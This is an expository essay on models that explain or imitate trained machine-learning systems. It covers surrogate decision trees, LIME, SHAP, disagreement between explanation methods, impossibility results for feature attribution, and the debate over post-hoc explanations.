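# Models of Machine-Learning Models: What They Explain, What They Predict and When to Trust Them

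## What is a model of a machine-learning model, and why build one?

A model of a machine-learning model is a representation built to explain, predict or control a trained machine-learning system. Examples include a one-page decision tree that summarizes a bank's large credit-scoring network, a diagram of the parts of a language model that do addition, and a plot of how often an image classifier fails in fog. Companies and governments now rely on trained systems for decisions about people. Many of these systems are too large to read, so a smaller description is often the only practical way to find out what they do.

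We call the trained system the *target model* and the representation of it the *meta-model*, because the word "model" could refer to either.

### How a trained model comes about

In machine learning, a computer program finds a pattern in data, so no programmer has to specify it. For example, a bank that wants to estimate the risk of a loan has records of past applicants, each pairing a description x (income, age, address) with a label y (repaid or not). Engineers choose an architecture, which fixes the general shape of the calculation but leaves many numbers, called parameters, open. In a neural network, most parameters are weights, each of which sets how strongly one simple unit, a "neuron", influences another. Every choice of weights w gives a different function from applicants to risk scores.

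The learning algorithm picks the weights. In the usual procedure, which Stein and Raidl (2026) set out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, it searches for weights that make the average error on the n training examples small:

(1/n) Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ; w) is the prediction for example i, and the loss L measures how far that prediction is from the true label. Most learning algorithms use some form of gradient descent. They start from initial weights and repeatedly shift them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers then test the result on examples they held back from training. If it does badly, they change the settings and start again. The trained model is the final function, with its weights fixed.

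### A stand-in to reason with

Philosophers of science use "model" in a different sense, to mean a stand-in from which people draw conclusions about a target. A doctor, for example, learns about a bone by looking at an X-ray. Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) makes it a condition that any account of scientific representation has to meet. Labelling alone does not meet it, because declaring that a salt shaker stands for Madagascar does not let anyone learn about Madagascar by studying the shaker.

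Two more points from the same entry matter for meta-models. First, a misrepresentation is still a representation, so a decision tree that misrepresents the bank's network is still a model of it, though a bad one. Calling something a meta-model is therefore easy, and the hard part is showing that it is accurate enough for its job. Second, a representation doesn't have to be a copy. Lewis Carroll joked about mapmakers who drew a map as large as the country and then had no use for it. A weight-for-weight copy of a network would likewise be a perfectly accurate but useless meta-model.

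Three letters keep the layers apart:

- f is the phenomenon, the real relation between inputs and outcomes, such as the relation between applicants' circumstances and whether they repay.
- h is the target model, which approximates f.
- g is the meta-model, which describes h.

One can ask whether g gives the same outputs as h, whether the steps in g match the steps h computes, and whether h gets f right. The answers can easily differ. Suppose that, according to g, the bank's network marks down applicants from one postal district. This can be true of h even if the district has no bearing on repayment.

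In older sciences the middle layer was usually readable. A physicist's equations contain terms for temperature or pressure, and you can see what each one contributes. Buijsman and Durán (2024) point out in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that machine-learning models mostly lack explicit representations of physical quantities. Somebody has to construct g because h does not show what its parts represent.

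### Why access to every weight is not enough

The owner of a network can print out all its weights, and *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that deep networks are fully transparent in a straightforwardly mathematical sense. The training procedure is also known. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. But nobody can tell what algorithm the trained network carries out just by reading its weights.

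Machine-learning models are hard to understand partly because of their size. Buijsman and Durán put a typical model at millions of weights and the largest at trillions. The rest of the difficulty is usually described using an idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at time t if that person "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the person's nature. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data, and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

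*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies the definition to machine learning. Weights interact nonlinearly, so a developer who knows each one separately still knows little about what they do together. The elements that would explain an output may also be high-level representations that do not map neatly onto individual weights, so a developer can know every weight without knowing the relevant elements. Zednik also stresses that opacity is relative to a person. A bank teller can use the loan system knowing only what the income field and the risk score mean, while the engineer who repairs it needs to know about the variables in between.

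The weak spot in the definition is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises this problem for simulations, and it also applies to networks. If the computation is divided into a few large pieces, a scientist can know them all and the process is not opaque. If it is divided into single additions, no human can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems better for present purposes because it allows for degrees, so a good meta-model can make a network less opaque without making it transparent.

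Researchers disagree about how opaque large networks are. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that they first looked for neurons that each matched one concept and did not find them. In 2023 they had some success with combinations of neurons, but by 2025 many of those combinations looked vaguer than they had at first. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, argues that most neurons in large models are understandable after all. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the central estimate that, in preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but the excitement is overdone, partly because people compare the 90% with an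 older, much lower figure that measures something different. If the estimate holds up, it weakens the claim that a network's parts match no human concepts. Researchers would still need meta-models, because any description of what each neuron does and how the neurons combine is a meta-model.

A system's opacity also does not determine whether people should trust it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) observes that people may come to trust a method without understanding how it works. Buijsman and Durán describe a view that validation tests, a record of past success and expert knowledge can justify belief in a model's outputs. A bank that only wants good predictions on average may need little more than an error rate, but an applicant cannot learn from an error rate why the bank refused them.

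### What meta-models describe, and what people use them for

Some meta-models cover a single output, as in "the network refused this loan because of two missed payments". Others, such as a decision tree fitted to imitate the network across all applicants (a *surrogate*), cover the whole input-output function. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020), a guide for researchers who design explanations, distinguishes explaining specific decisions from understanding how inputs relate to outputs, and mentions understanding the inner workings as a further aim.

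Describing a model's internals takes different methods. Emmanuel Ameisen, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that language models are "almost grown", so his team studies them somewhat as a biologist studies a mouse. They look at which parts become active in which contexts, then guess which behaviour one part produces. That guess is a small meta-model of the internals, and they test it by switching the part off and seeing whether the behaviour stops.

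A meta-model can also describe the course of training. Stein and Raidl distinguish "prediction opacity", ignorance of what patterns the finished function encodes, from "learning opacity", ignorance of how the weights came to change as they did. Even designers with full access to the training run face learning opacity. Stein and Raidl propose treating training as a dynamical system in which the state is the set of all weight values, the learning algorithm updates the state at each step, and the training data are the environment. An engineer might use such a description to predict how fast training will converge, or to explain why some networks begin to handle new cases only long after they have fitted their training examples. But small changes in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, each update feeds into the next, and the outcome depends on the particular data. Stein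 and Raidl suspect that some learning opacity is irreducible because these properties are basic to how networks learn.

Models of models also differ in purpose. *Modelling Machine Learning Models* (Fabra-Boluda, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2018, in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*) gives examples of two purposes. To *explain* a medical classifier to a patient who understands only blood pressure and body mass index, one could fit a small decision tree to the classifier's outputs using those two variables. To *predict* how a classifier copes with noisy data, one could measure its performance at several noise levels and fit a straight line. The line estimates performance at untested noise levels but doesn't explain why noise reduces it.

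The 2018 chapter also gives an example of a meta-model for *intervening*. Suppose a loan system takes seven inputs and an applicant can change only the seventh, the amount. One trains a new model that takes the other six inputs and the desired answer, and returns an amount. The chapter concedes that this amount need not be the best one for the applicant, and suggests replacing the desired answer with a measure of the applicant's benefit. In either version, the new model has learned only which amounts tend to go with a given result, so a careful applicant would test the suggested amount on the original system before relying on it.

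### Trained models as systems with behaviour

Behind these examples stands a general argument in four parts. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues hold that researchers should study trained models as complex behavioural systems, that a good account of one depends on its user's goals and concepts, that the task is much like modelling a mind, and that more machine learning is the way to do it. (They write M for the target model, A for the abstraction and U for the user; M is h and A is g.)

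In practice, outsiders can often only query a system. With unlimited queries, they could in theory extract a complete set of rules, but there might be far too many to follow. Biologists and psychologists face the same difficulty, so they choose the aspects that interest them, run experiments on those, and build a theory of part of the behaviour.

Much recent work on the internals of networks rests on a stricter idea of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation as mechanistic only if it concerns the network itself, traces a continuous causal chain from cause to effect, can turn out false, and is "ontic". The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says an explanation is ontic if it refers to real entities within the model. The straight line for noise and the patient's tree both fail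 this test. But the definition only sets the scope of one field, and does not show that behavioural accounts are useless, or even that they explain nothing. It is still contested whether behaviour alone is enough to tell how a system will act in untried circumstances.

Medicine gives the clearest example of how a model depends on its user. A patient wants to hear about infection or inflammation, not about the laboratory variables the classifier uses or the other diseases it can diagnose. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett and colleagues (2018) similarly sort people by their role in relation to a system. In Zednik's retelling of the loan case, these roles include the teller who enters the data, the officer who decides, the applicant, the engineers and the outside examiner. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) goes further and holds that no complex system has a single perfect model, so the modeller's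 objectives always shape what the model represents.

Beisbart objects to definitions that make opacity "a matter of arbitrary interests", and an account that only has to suit its user could be pleasant and false. The disagreement shrinks once we separate relevance from truth. The user's interests can settle which facts about h are worth reporting, but they cannot make a report true. The 2018 chapter acknowledges that the accuracy of the patient's two-variable tree "may not be excellent", since the classifier uses many more variables. How much accuracy one may give up for intelligibility, and who decides, remains open.

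The comparison with minds comes from ordinary talk. People recommend a doctor as reliable, or as prone to order many tests, and the description can be accurate without including any medical details. The chapter proposes meta-models that use traits of this sort. Some of the same researchers had already borrowed a tool from educational testing. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues treat classifiers as test-takers and data points as exam questions of varying difficulty, and estimate each classifier's ability from its answers. Zednik likewise thinks that people who explain networks can adopt norms from cognitive science. None of this requires a network to have a mind. Whether one may also describe a network in terms of beliefs and desires (the *intentional stance*) is a separate and more disputed question.

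The chapter supports its call for more machine learning mainly with sketches. One is to train a model to predict a classifier's errors from age and gender, and so discover, for example, that it works well for young men and badly for older women. Another is to search statistically for a few hidden factors that jointly underlie a classifier's inputs, predictions and true labels. A third, which *Cracking black-box models* later took up, is to train a classifier to recognise what kind of learning technique produced an unknown system. The chapter acknowledges that each sketch would need its own paper. A learned meta-model may also be as opaque as its target. The chapter's examples avoid this by keeping g small, with a line or a short tree, but a small g leaves more out.

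In a later study by the same group, *Family and Prejudice*, Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues (2020) compared 65 learning techniques on 75 classification problems. They generated artificial test inputs by drawing each attribute separately, which produces combinations that never occur in the training data. They then measured agreement between each pair of trained models using Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of inputs on which two models agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Models from different techniques behaved alike where training data were dense and diverged where data were sparse. A learned meta-model is also a trained model, so g may match h closely on ordinary cases but differ from it on unusual ones, where a user has the least other evidence to go on.

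## What does a simpler stand-in show about the model it imitates?

A surrogate, such as the short decision tree that imitates the bank's network, learns from the outputs of the target model h, not from repayment records. It therefore gives information about the network and only indirectly about borrowers. Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 95% of applications. Whether it is safe to conclude that the network works the same way as the tree depends on which applications make up that 95% and on what the reader wants to know.

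### One tree for the whole network

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks around 1990. Several early methods needed a special architecture or training procedure, and others produced rule sets that were too complex to follow. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided both problems by treating the network as an oracle to query at will.

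Their algorithm, TREPAN, first has the network label its own training examples. It then grows a decision tree one question at a time. Ordinary tree-growing methods run short of data towards the bottom of the tree, because few training examples get that far. TREPAN makes up new examples that satisfy every earlier answer on the path, and the network labels those too. In the experiments each question rested on at least 1,000 examples. To choose where to add the next question, the algorithm scores each open node n by

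reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Each node's score is the estimated share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network still disagree. The tree could have at most 15 questions, and this score places them where they can remove the most disagreement.

Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of held-out test examples on which the tree's classification matches the network's. They measured it on four tasks:

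| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were also more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data (81.8% against 71.0% for heart disease), so the networks had learned patterns worth copying.

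A tree can agree with a network on most examples and still repeat fewer than half of the network's mistakes. In a task with two classes, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. On the promoter task they disagree on 14.3% of examples, and the network is right 3 percentage points more often, so the tree is right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of examples. The network is wrong on 9.4% of examples, so the tree repeats only about 40% of its mistakes. The same calculation for heart disease gives about 90%. An engineer therefore couldn't use the promoter tree to explain most of the network's mistakes. *NN2Rules* (2022), a later rule-extraction paper, measures fidelity separately on the cases that the network gets wrong, because people often use explanations for debugging.

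The choice of queries also affects what the stand-in shows. TREPAN draws each feature separately, as Fabra-Boluda and colleagues did, so part of the tree may describe how the network treats impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) instead draws queries from a statistical model (a mixture of Gaussians) fitted to the inputs, and reports higher fidelity than standard decision trees on every problem tested.

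Even perfect agreement on realistic inputs would not establish how the network works. Suppose the network relies on income, which is closely correlated with postal district in the bank's region. A tree that uses only the district could match the network on nearly every applicant, but the two would disagree if a well-paid applicant moved to a poor district. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement in outputs external fidelity and agreement in the decision process internal fidelity, and warns that external fidelity does not guarantee internal fidelity. One general-purpose check on internal fidelity is to compare which features matter most to the surrogate and to the target model, though the reliability of this check depends on the method used to measure feature importance.

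### LIME: a line around one input

The best-known way to measure it grew out of surrogates themselves. A network may be too complicated for any short tree to imitate everywhere and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built on this idea with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a single prediction at a time. For a text classifier it goes as follows:

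1. Describe the input x as a list of the words present in it. (For an image, use patches of similar pixels.)
2. Make many variations by deleting words at random.
3. Ask h to score every variation.
4. Weight each variation z by its closeness to x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
5. Fit a linear model g to the weighted scores, allowing at most K words to have a nonzero weight.

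The words with the largest weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

L(h, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (h(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the list of words in z, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. In step 5 the penalty is infinite for more than K words and zero otherwise.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product-review classifiers after training them in a way that revealed which features they used. The classifiers could use at most ten features for any one review, and LIME found more than 90% of those features. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue.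 After they saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

This is good evidence that LIME can expose a crude shortcut. It is weaker evidence that LIME can reveal subtle behaviour, because the review classifiers were simple enough to read without LIME and the wolf classifier had one dominant cue. The form of the explanation also limits what it can show, since no list of image patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that h may curve so sharply, even close to x, that no line describes it faithfully. They suggest estimating how well g fits and showing the estimate to the user.

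### How near is near?

A goodness-of-fit figure does not always help, as a one-line example shows. Let the target model be h(x) = x³ and the input be 0. (LIME proper switches features on and off. The example keeps one continuous feature so that the sums stay short.) Fit a least-squares line to h over all points between −w and w, with equal weight on each. By symmetry the line passes through the origin, and its slope is

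∫ z · z³ dz / ∫ z² dz = (2w⁵/5) / (2w³/3) = 3w²/5

The slope is 0.6 with w = 1 and 2.4 with w = 2, but the true derivative at 0 is 0. If an explanation uses the slope as the importance of x, that importance could be almost any positive number, depending on w, a setting that users rarely see.

The usual fidelity score for a line is R², the share of the variation in h that the line captures. Here it is

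(9w⁴/25) · (w²/3) / (w⁶/7) = 0.84

The width cancels, so every line gets the same fairly good score and R² can't be used to choose between them. The same problem arises with bell-shaped weights like LIME's, where the slope grows with the square of the width but R² is always 0.6. The raw squared error shrinks as the window narrows, but this is true for any smooth function, so minimising it would always select the narrowest window, whatever the user had asked.

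Each line is the right answer to some question. The slope of 2.4 correctly describes the best linear summary of h between −2 and 2. It becomes an error when someone reads it as the effect of a small change at 0. (Whether a description that is false in this way can still explain something is a separate matter, which Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, takes up.)

Later work on LIME has concentrated on a different weakness, its random sampling. Two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations, as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants meant to improve LIME's stability, its fidelity and its fit to particular kinds of data. More or better samples can fix the instability, but they can't determine which width to use, because the slopes of 0.6 and 2.4 involve no sampling.

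### SHAP: dividing up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, tried to replace LIME's hand-picked settings with a principle. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as players in a team and the prediction as a payoff to divide among them. It uses a formula from game theory, the Shapley value. For a model with d features, the share of feature i is

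φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the expected prediction of h when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected prediction when feature i is also known, and the first bracket weights that change so that the sum is its average over all the orders in which one could learn the features.

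Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to applicants who have both a steady job and no missed payments, and 0 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have a steady job and, independently, half have no missed payments, so the average score is 0.25. For an applicant with both, learning about the job first raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5, and learning about it second raises the score from 0.5 to 1. The job's share is the average of these two increases, 0.25 and 0.5, which is 0.375. The payment record's share is the same, and the average score plus the two shares equals the applicant's score (0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1).

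SHAP thus divides the gap between the average prediction and this one among the applicant's features. It does not measure how the score would change if the applicant's features changed. Losing the job would cut the score by 1, not by the 0.375 that SHAP attributes to having it. A feature's SHAP value can differ from the effect of changing that feature even for a linear model with independent features, where φᵢ is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it.

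Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, absent features get nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem determines how to divide v, but someone still has to choose v. One option is to fill in the unknown features with values typical of people who share the known values. Another is to draw them from the whole population, as if the features were independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports that the two options agree only when the features are independent.

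SHAP is also closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee show that fitting LIME's linear model with different weights produces Shapley values. Those weights are as large for variations that keep one feature as for variations that keep all but one. SHAP's surrogate therefore has to fit cases very unlike x, to which LIME would give little weight.

### When explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked how often explanation methods conflict. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs, but did not expect the raw numbers to match.

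Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these concerns. One, rank agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations place in the same position. They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP (the regression version of SHAP) and four methods based on gradients, the rates at which the model's output changes with each feature. The data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

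Agreement between the methods varied widely. For a news classifier, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a network trained on data about the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some people. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over image patches, but two of the gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

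In a further study, 14 practitioners said they encountered such conflicts at work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, and another 36% had no clear way to decide. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that the choice of explanation is often arbitrary. Sullivan notes that people can also design explanations to mislead.

Two explanation methods can disagree even when neither is mistaken. Take the linear model 2x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 5). The gradient method ranks x₁ first because its weight is 2, while the weight of x₂ is 1. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the input, and it ranks x₂ first because the product is 5 for x₂ and 2 for x₁. Both calculations are correct, and the model is fully known. Sarpong and Commey argue on such grounds that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is right until one has stated the assumptions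 behind each. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions, including the reference input and the treatment of missing features. If researchers adopted it, readers could at least tell a real conflict from a difference in definitions.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) go further and try to remove the conflict, which they trace to interactions and statistical dependence between features. Their example is the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A method that averages over x₂ gives x₁ no effect, because 3x₁ and −3x₁ cancel. A method that keeps x₂ at its actual value gives x₁ an effect of 3x₁x₂. If one splits the inputs by the value of x₂, both methods give 3x₁ where x₂ is 1 and −3x₁ where it is −1. The algorithm searches for such splits automatically. This seems a real improvement when a few splits are enough, since the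 splits also show the user the interaction. A model with many interactions would need many groups, and the result would be hard to read.

An earlier proposal, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), changes the target model instead. It adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so developers can adjust how much the methods agree. This helps teams that want consistent explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that methods that agree closely can all be wrong. It also stresses that a single method can give different explanations under different settings, as in the cubic example.

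Choosing between equally accurate models can also change which features an explanation credits for the predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictive behaviour could get substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based models and other types. Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, so two models with the same scores on every possible input would get the same values from the same calculation. Any differences must therefore come from scores or inputs that the comparison of predictions left out, or from how the values were calculated.

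### Questions that an attribution cannot answer

Many users have a definite question, such as whether a higher income would raise their score, and h determines the correct answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether attributions can answer such questions. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to h(x) minus the average output over a baseline, which is a chosen set of reference inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever h is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to x. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

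Pick a feature, a small interval around its current value, and two hypotheses about h inside that interval, say "rising" and "falling". A user sees only the attribution and has to choose. Let specificity be the guaranteed probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Then for any rule the user might follow,

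specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would do equally well, with 0.5 for each.

The proof constructs a counterexample by fixing any behaviour inside the interval and changing the function outside it until the average over the baseline produces any desired attribution. With one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal h(x) minus the average of h over the baseline. If the baseline is symmetric around 0, the functions h(x) = x and h(x) = −x both get an attribution of 0 at x = 0, though one rises and the other falls. The argument requires a baseline that extends outside the interval and a class of models rich enough to contain the altered functions, such as moderately large neural networks.

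These are worst-case guarantees, and attributions might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then checked whether a user could have inferred from the attributions which direction would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but failed on others, and no method beat guessing by much on images. The image result deserves less weight because each feature was a single pixel, and few users ask about single pixels.

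A simple way around the theorem is to query h directly. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help can change that one number and resubmit the form. Broader questions take more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues consider testing whether a classifier responds to a ten-pixel watermark. Assuming a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change, about 20,000 queries would detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works for a narrow question but not for a general survey of the model.

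Other work narrows or extends the negative result. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed. The example of the steady job and the clean payment record suggests why groups might help. Only the two together produce the score, so any split of the credit between them is a convention.

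*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines how feature rankings can change when a developer retrains a model. If two correlated features are equally useful, then for any trained model that ranks the first above the second, there is another with the same loss that ranks them the other way round. In a simulation where the features had equal true effects, the ranking flipped close to half the time for both versions of SHAP tested, however strongly the features were correlated. When the true effects differ, SHAP with realistic fill-in values can sometimes separate the two features. A ranking may therefore be correct for one trained network without showing which feature matters more in the world.

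### Familiar inputs and new ones

A surrogate can also fail on inputs far from those used to fit it. In the cubic example, the line fitted between −1 and 1 predicts 1.8 at x = 3, where the true value is 27.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked for the same failure in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one still open. It does this in its second attention layer, which compares vectors of numbers to determine which earlier positions to draw on.

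The researchers then simplified that layer and left the rest of the network unchanged. They either compressed the vectors to a few dimensions or sorted them into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. People often use both methods to make a network's internals readable. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified version often made different predictions, so anyone who had studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the network.

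The compressed vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, and lost finer detail. The coarse information was enough for familiar strings. A stand-in can also err by performing better than the original. A third simplification, which forced the layer to attend to exactly one earlier position, matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

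Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained to predict the next character of Java code, simplifying one attention component at a time. Agreement was consistently lower on languages the networks had not seen. The worst case was a component that apparently helps copy names from earlier in the code. Simplifying it cut agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. They saw no gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues to which bracket comes next.

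The networks were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might have larger effects than simplifying one component. Fitting the simplification on more varied inputs would probably close some of the gaps, but it might not close all of them, because compression keeps whatever varies most across the sample. A network can depend on a feature that varies very little except on unusual inputs.

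## Can a model of a model explain if it is partly false?

Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and everyone who has been a customer for less than two years. An applicant fails both tests, but the bank's letter gives only high debt as the reason. LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs for varied inputs, would treat the two features alike. (If it tried all four combinations of high or low debt and short or long time as a customer, and counted them equally, each feature would get a weight of 0.5.) The letter therefore omits one of the two reasons, and it rests on a weighted sum that the network does not compute. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an account like this can explain the refusal.

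### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models in the first place instead of adding explanations to unreadable ones. The central claim, in a passage that Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*, is that such explanations "must be wrong". The argument goes roughly as follows:

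1. An explanation that matched the black box on every input would equal the black box, and nobody would then need the black box.
2. So any explanation that people use alongside a black box is wrong somewhere.
3. In high-stakes decisions, wrong explanations can do serious harm.
4. For such decisions, developers can often build a readable model that is about as accurate.
5. So they should build that model.

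Step 1 uses "equal" loosely. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time always gives the same answer as the formula n(n + 1)/2 but takes different steps. Similarly, a short description could match a network's output on every input without being the network. Rudin's practical point still holds, because a bank that discovered the two rules above could run them instead of the network. In practice, a short and perfect description may not exist, or nobody may be able to find it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that producing explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models.

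Step 2 confuses incomplete explanations with false ones. "The network refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income" is entirely true, though it doesn't cover every refusal. A counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan with 5,000 less debt", can also be exactly true, and anyone with access to the network can check it. Step 2 therefore holds for a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole network, but not for every explanation.

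Some evidence supports step 3. Sullivan cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers for which LIME's and SHAP's explanations left out the most important feature. A lender could use the same method to hide its use of race. But the harm depends on how the explanation is used, and an engineer who follows a false lead while looking for bugs with LIME loses only an afternoon.

Step 4 is an empirical claim, and its truth varies by field. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so the lack of one shows little. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, describes two interpretable models that performed well. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 court cases to build a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Using only age and past failures to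 appear in court, it did as well as random forests (large collections of decision trees) that used 64 features. Letham, Rudin and colleagues built a short list of if-then rules for stroke risk that was not much worse than a random forest. But Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that many developers see a large advantage for neural networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation.

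Loan applications, like the court records, are tables of named quantities. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, cites results suggesting that readable models can match black boxes on this kind of data, and concludes that people should prefer readable models when they do. That conclusion doesn't depend on steps 1 and 2. If two models predict equally well and people can read only one, they have a good reason to choose that one even if some explanations of the other are true.

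### Useful falsehoods

The main reply to Rudin, for cases where people do use a black box, is that scientists already use models they know to be partly false. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes and economists with perfectly rational agents, although neither exists. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an *idealisation*.

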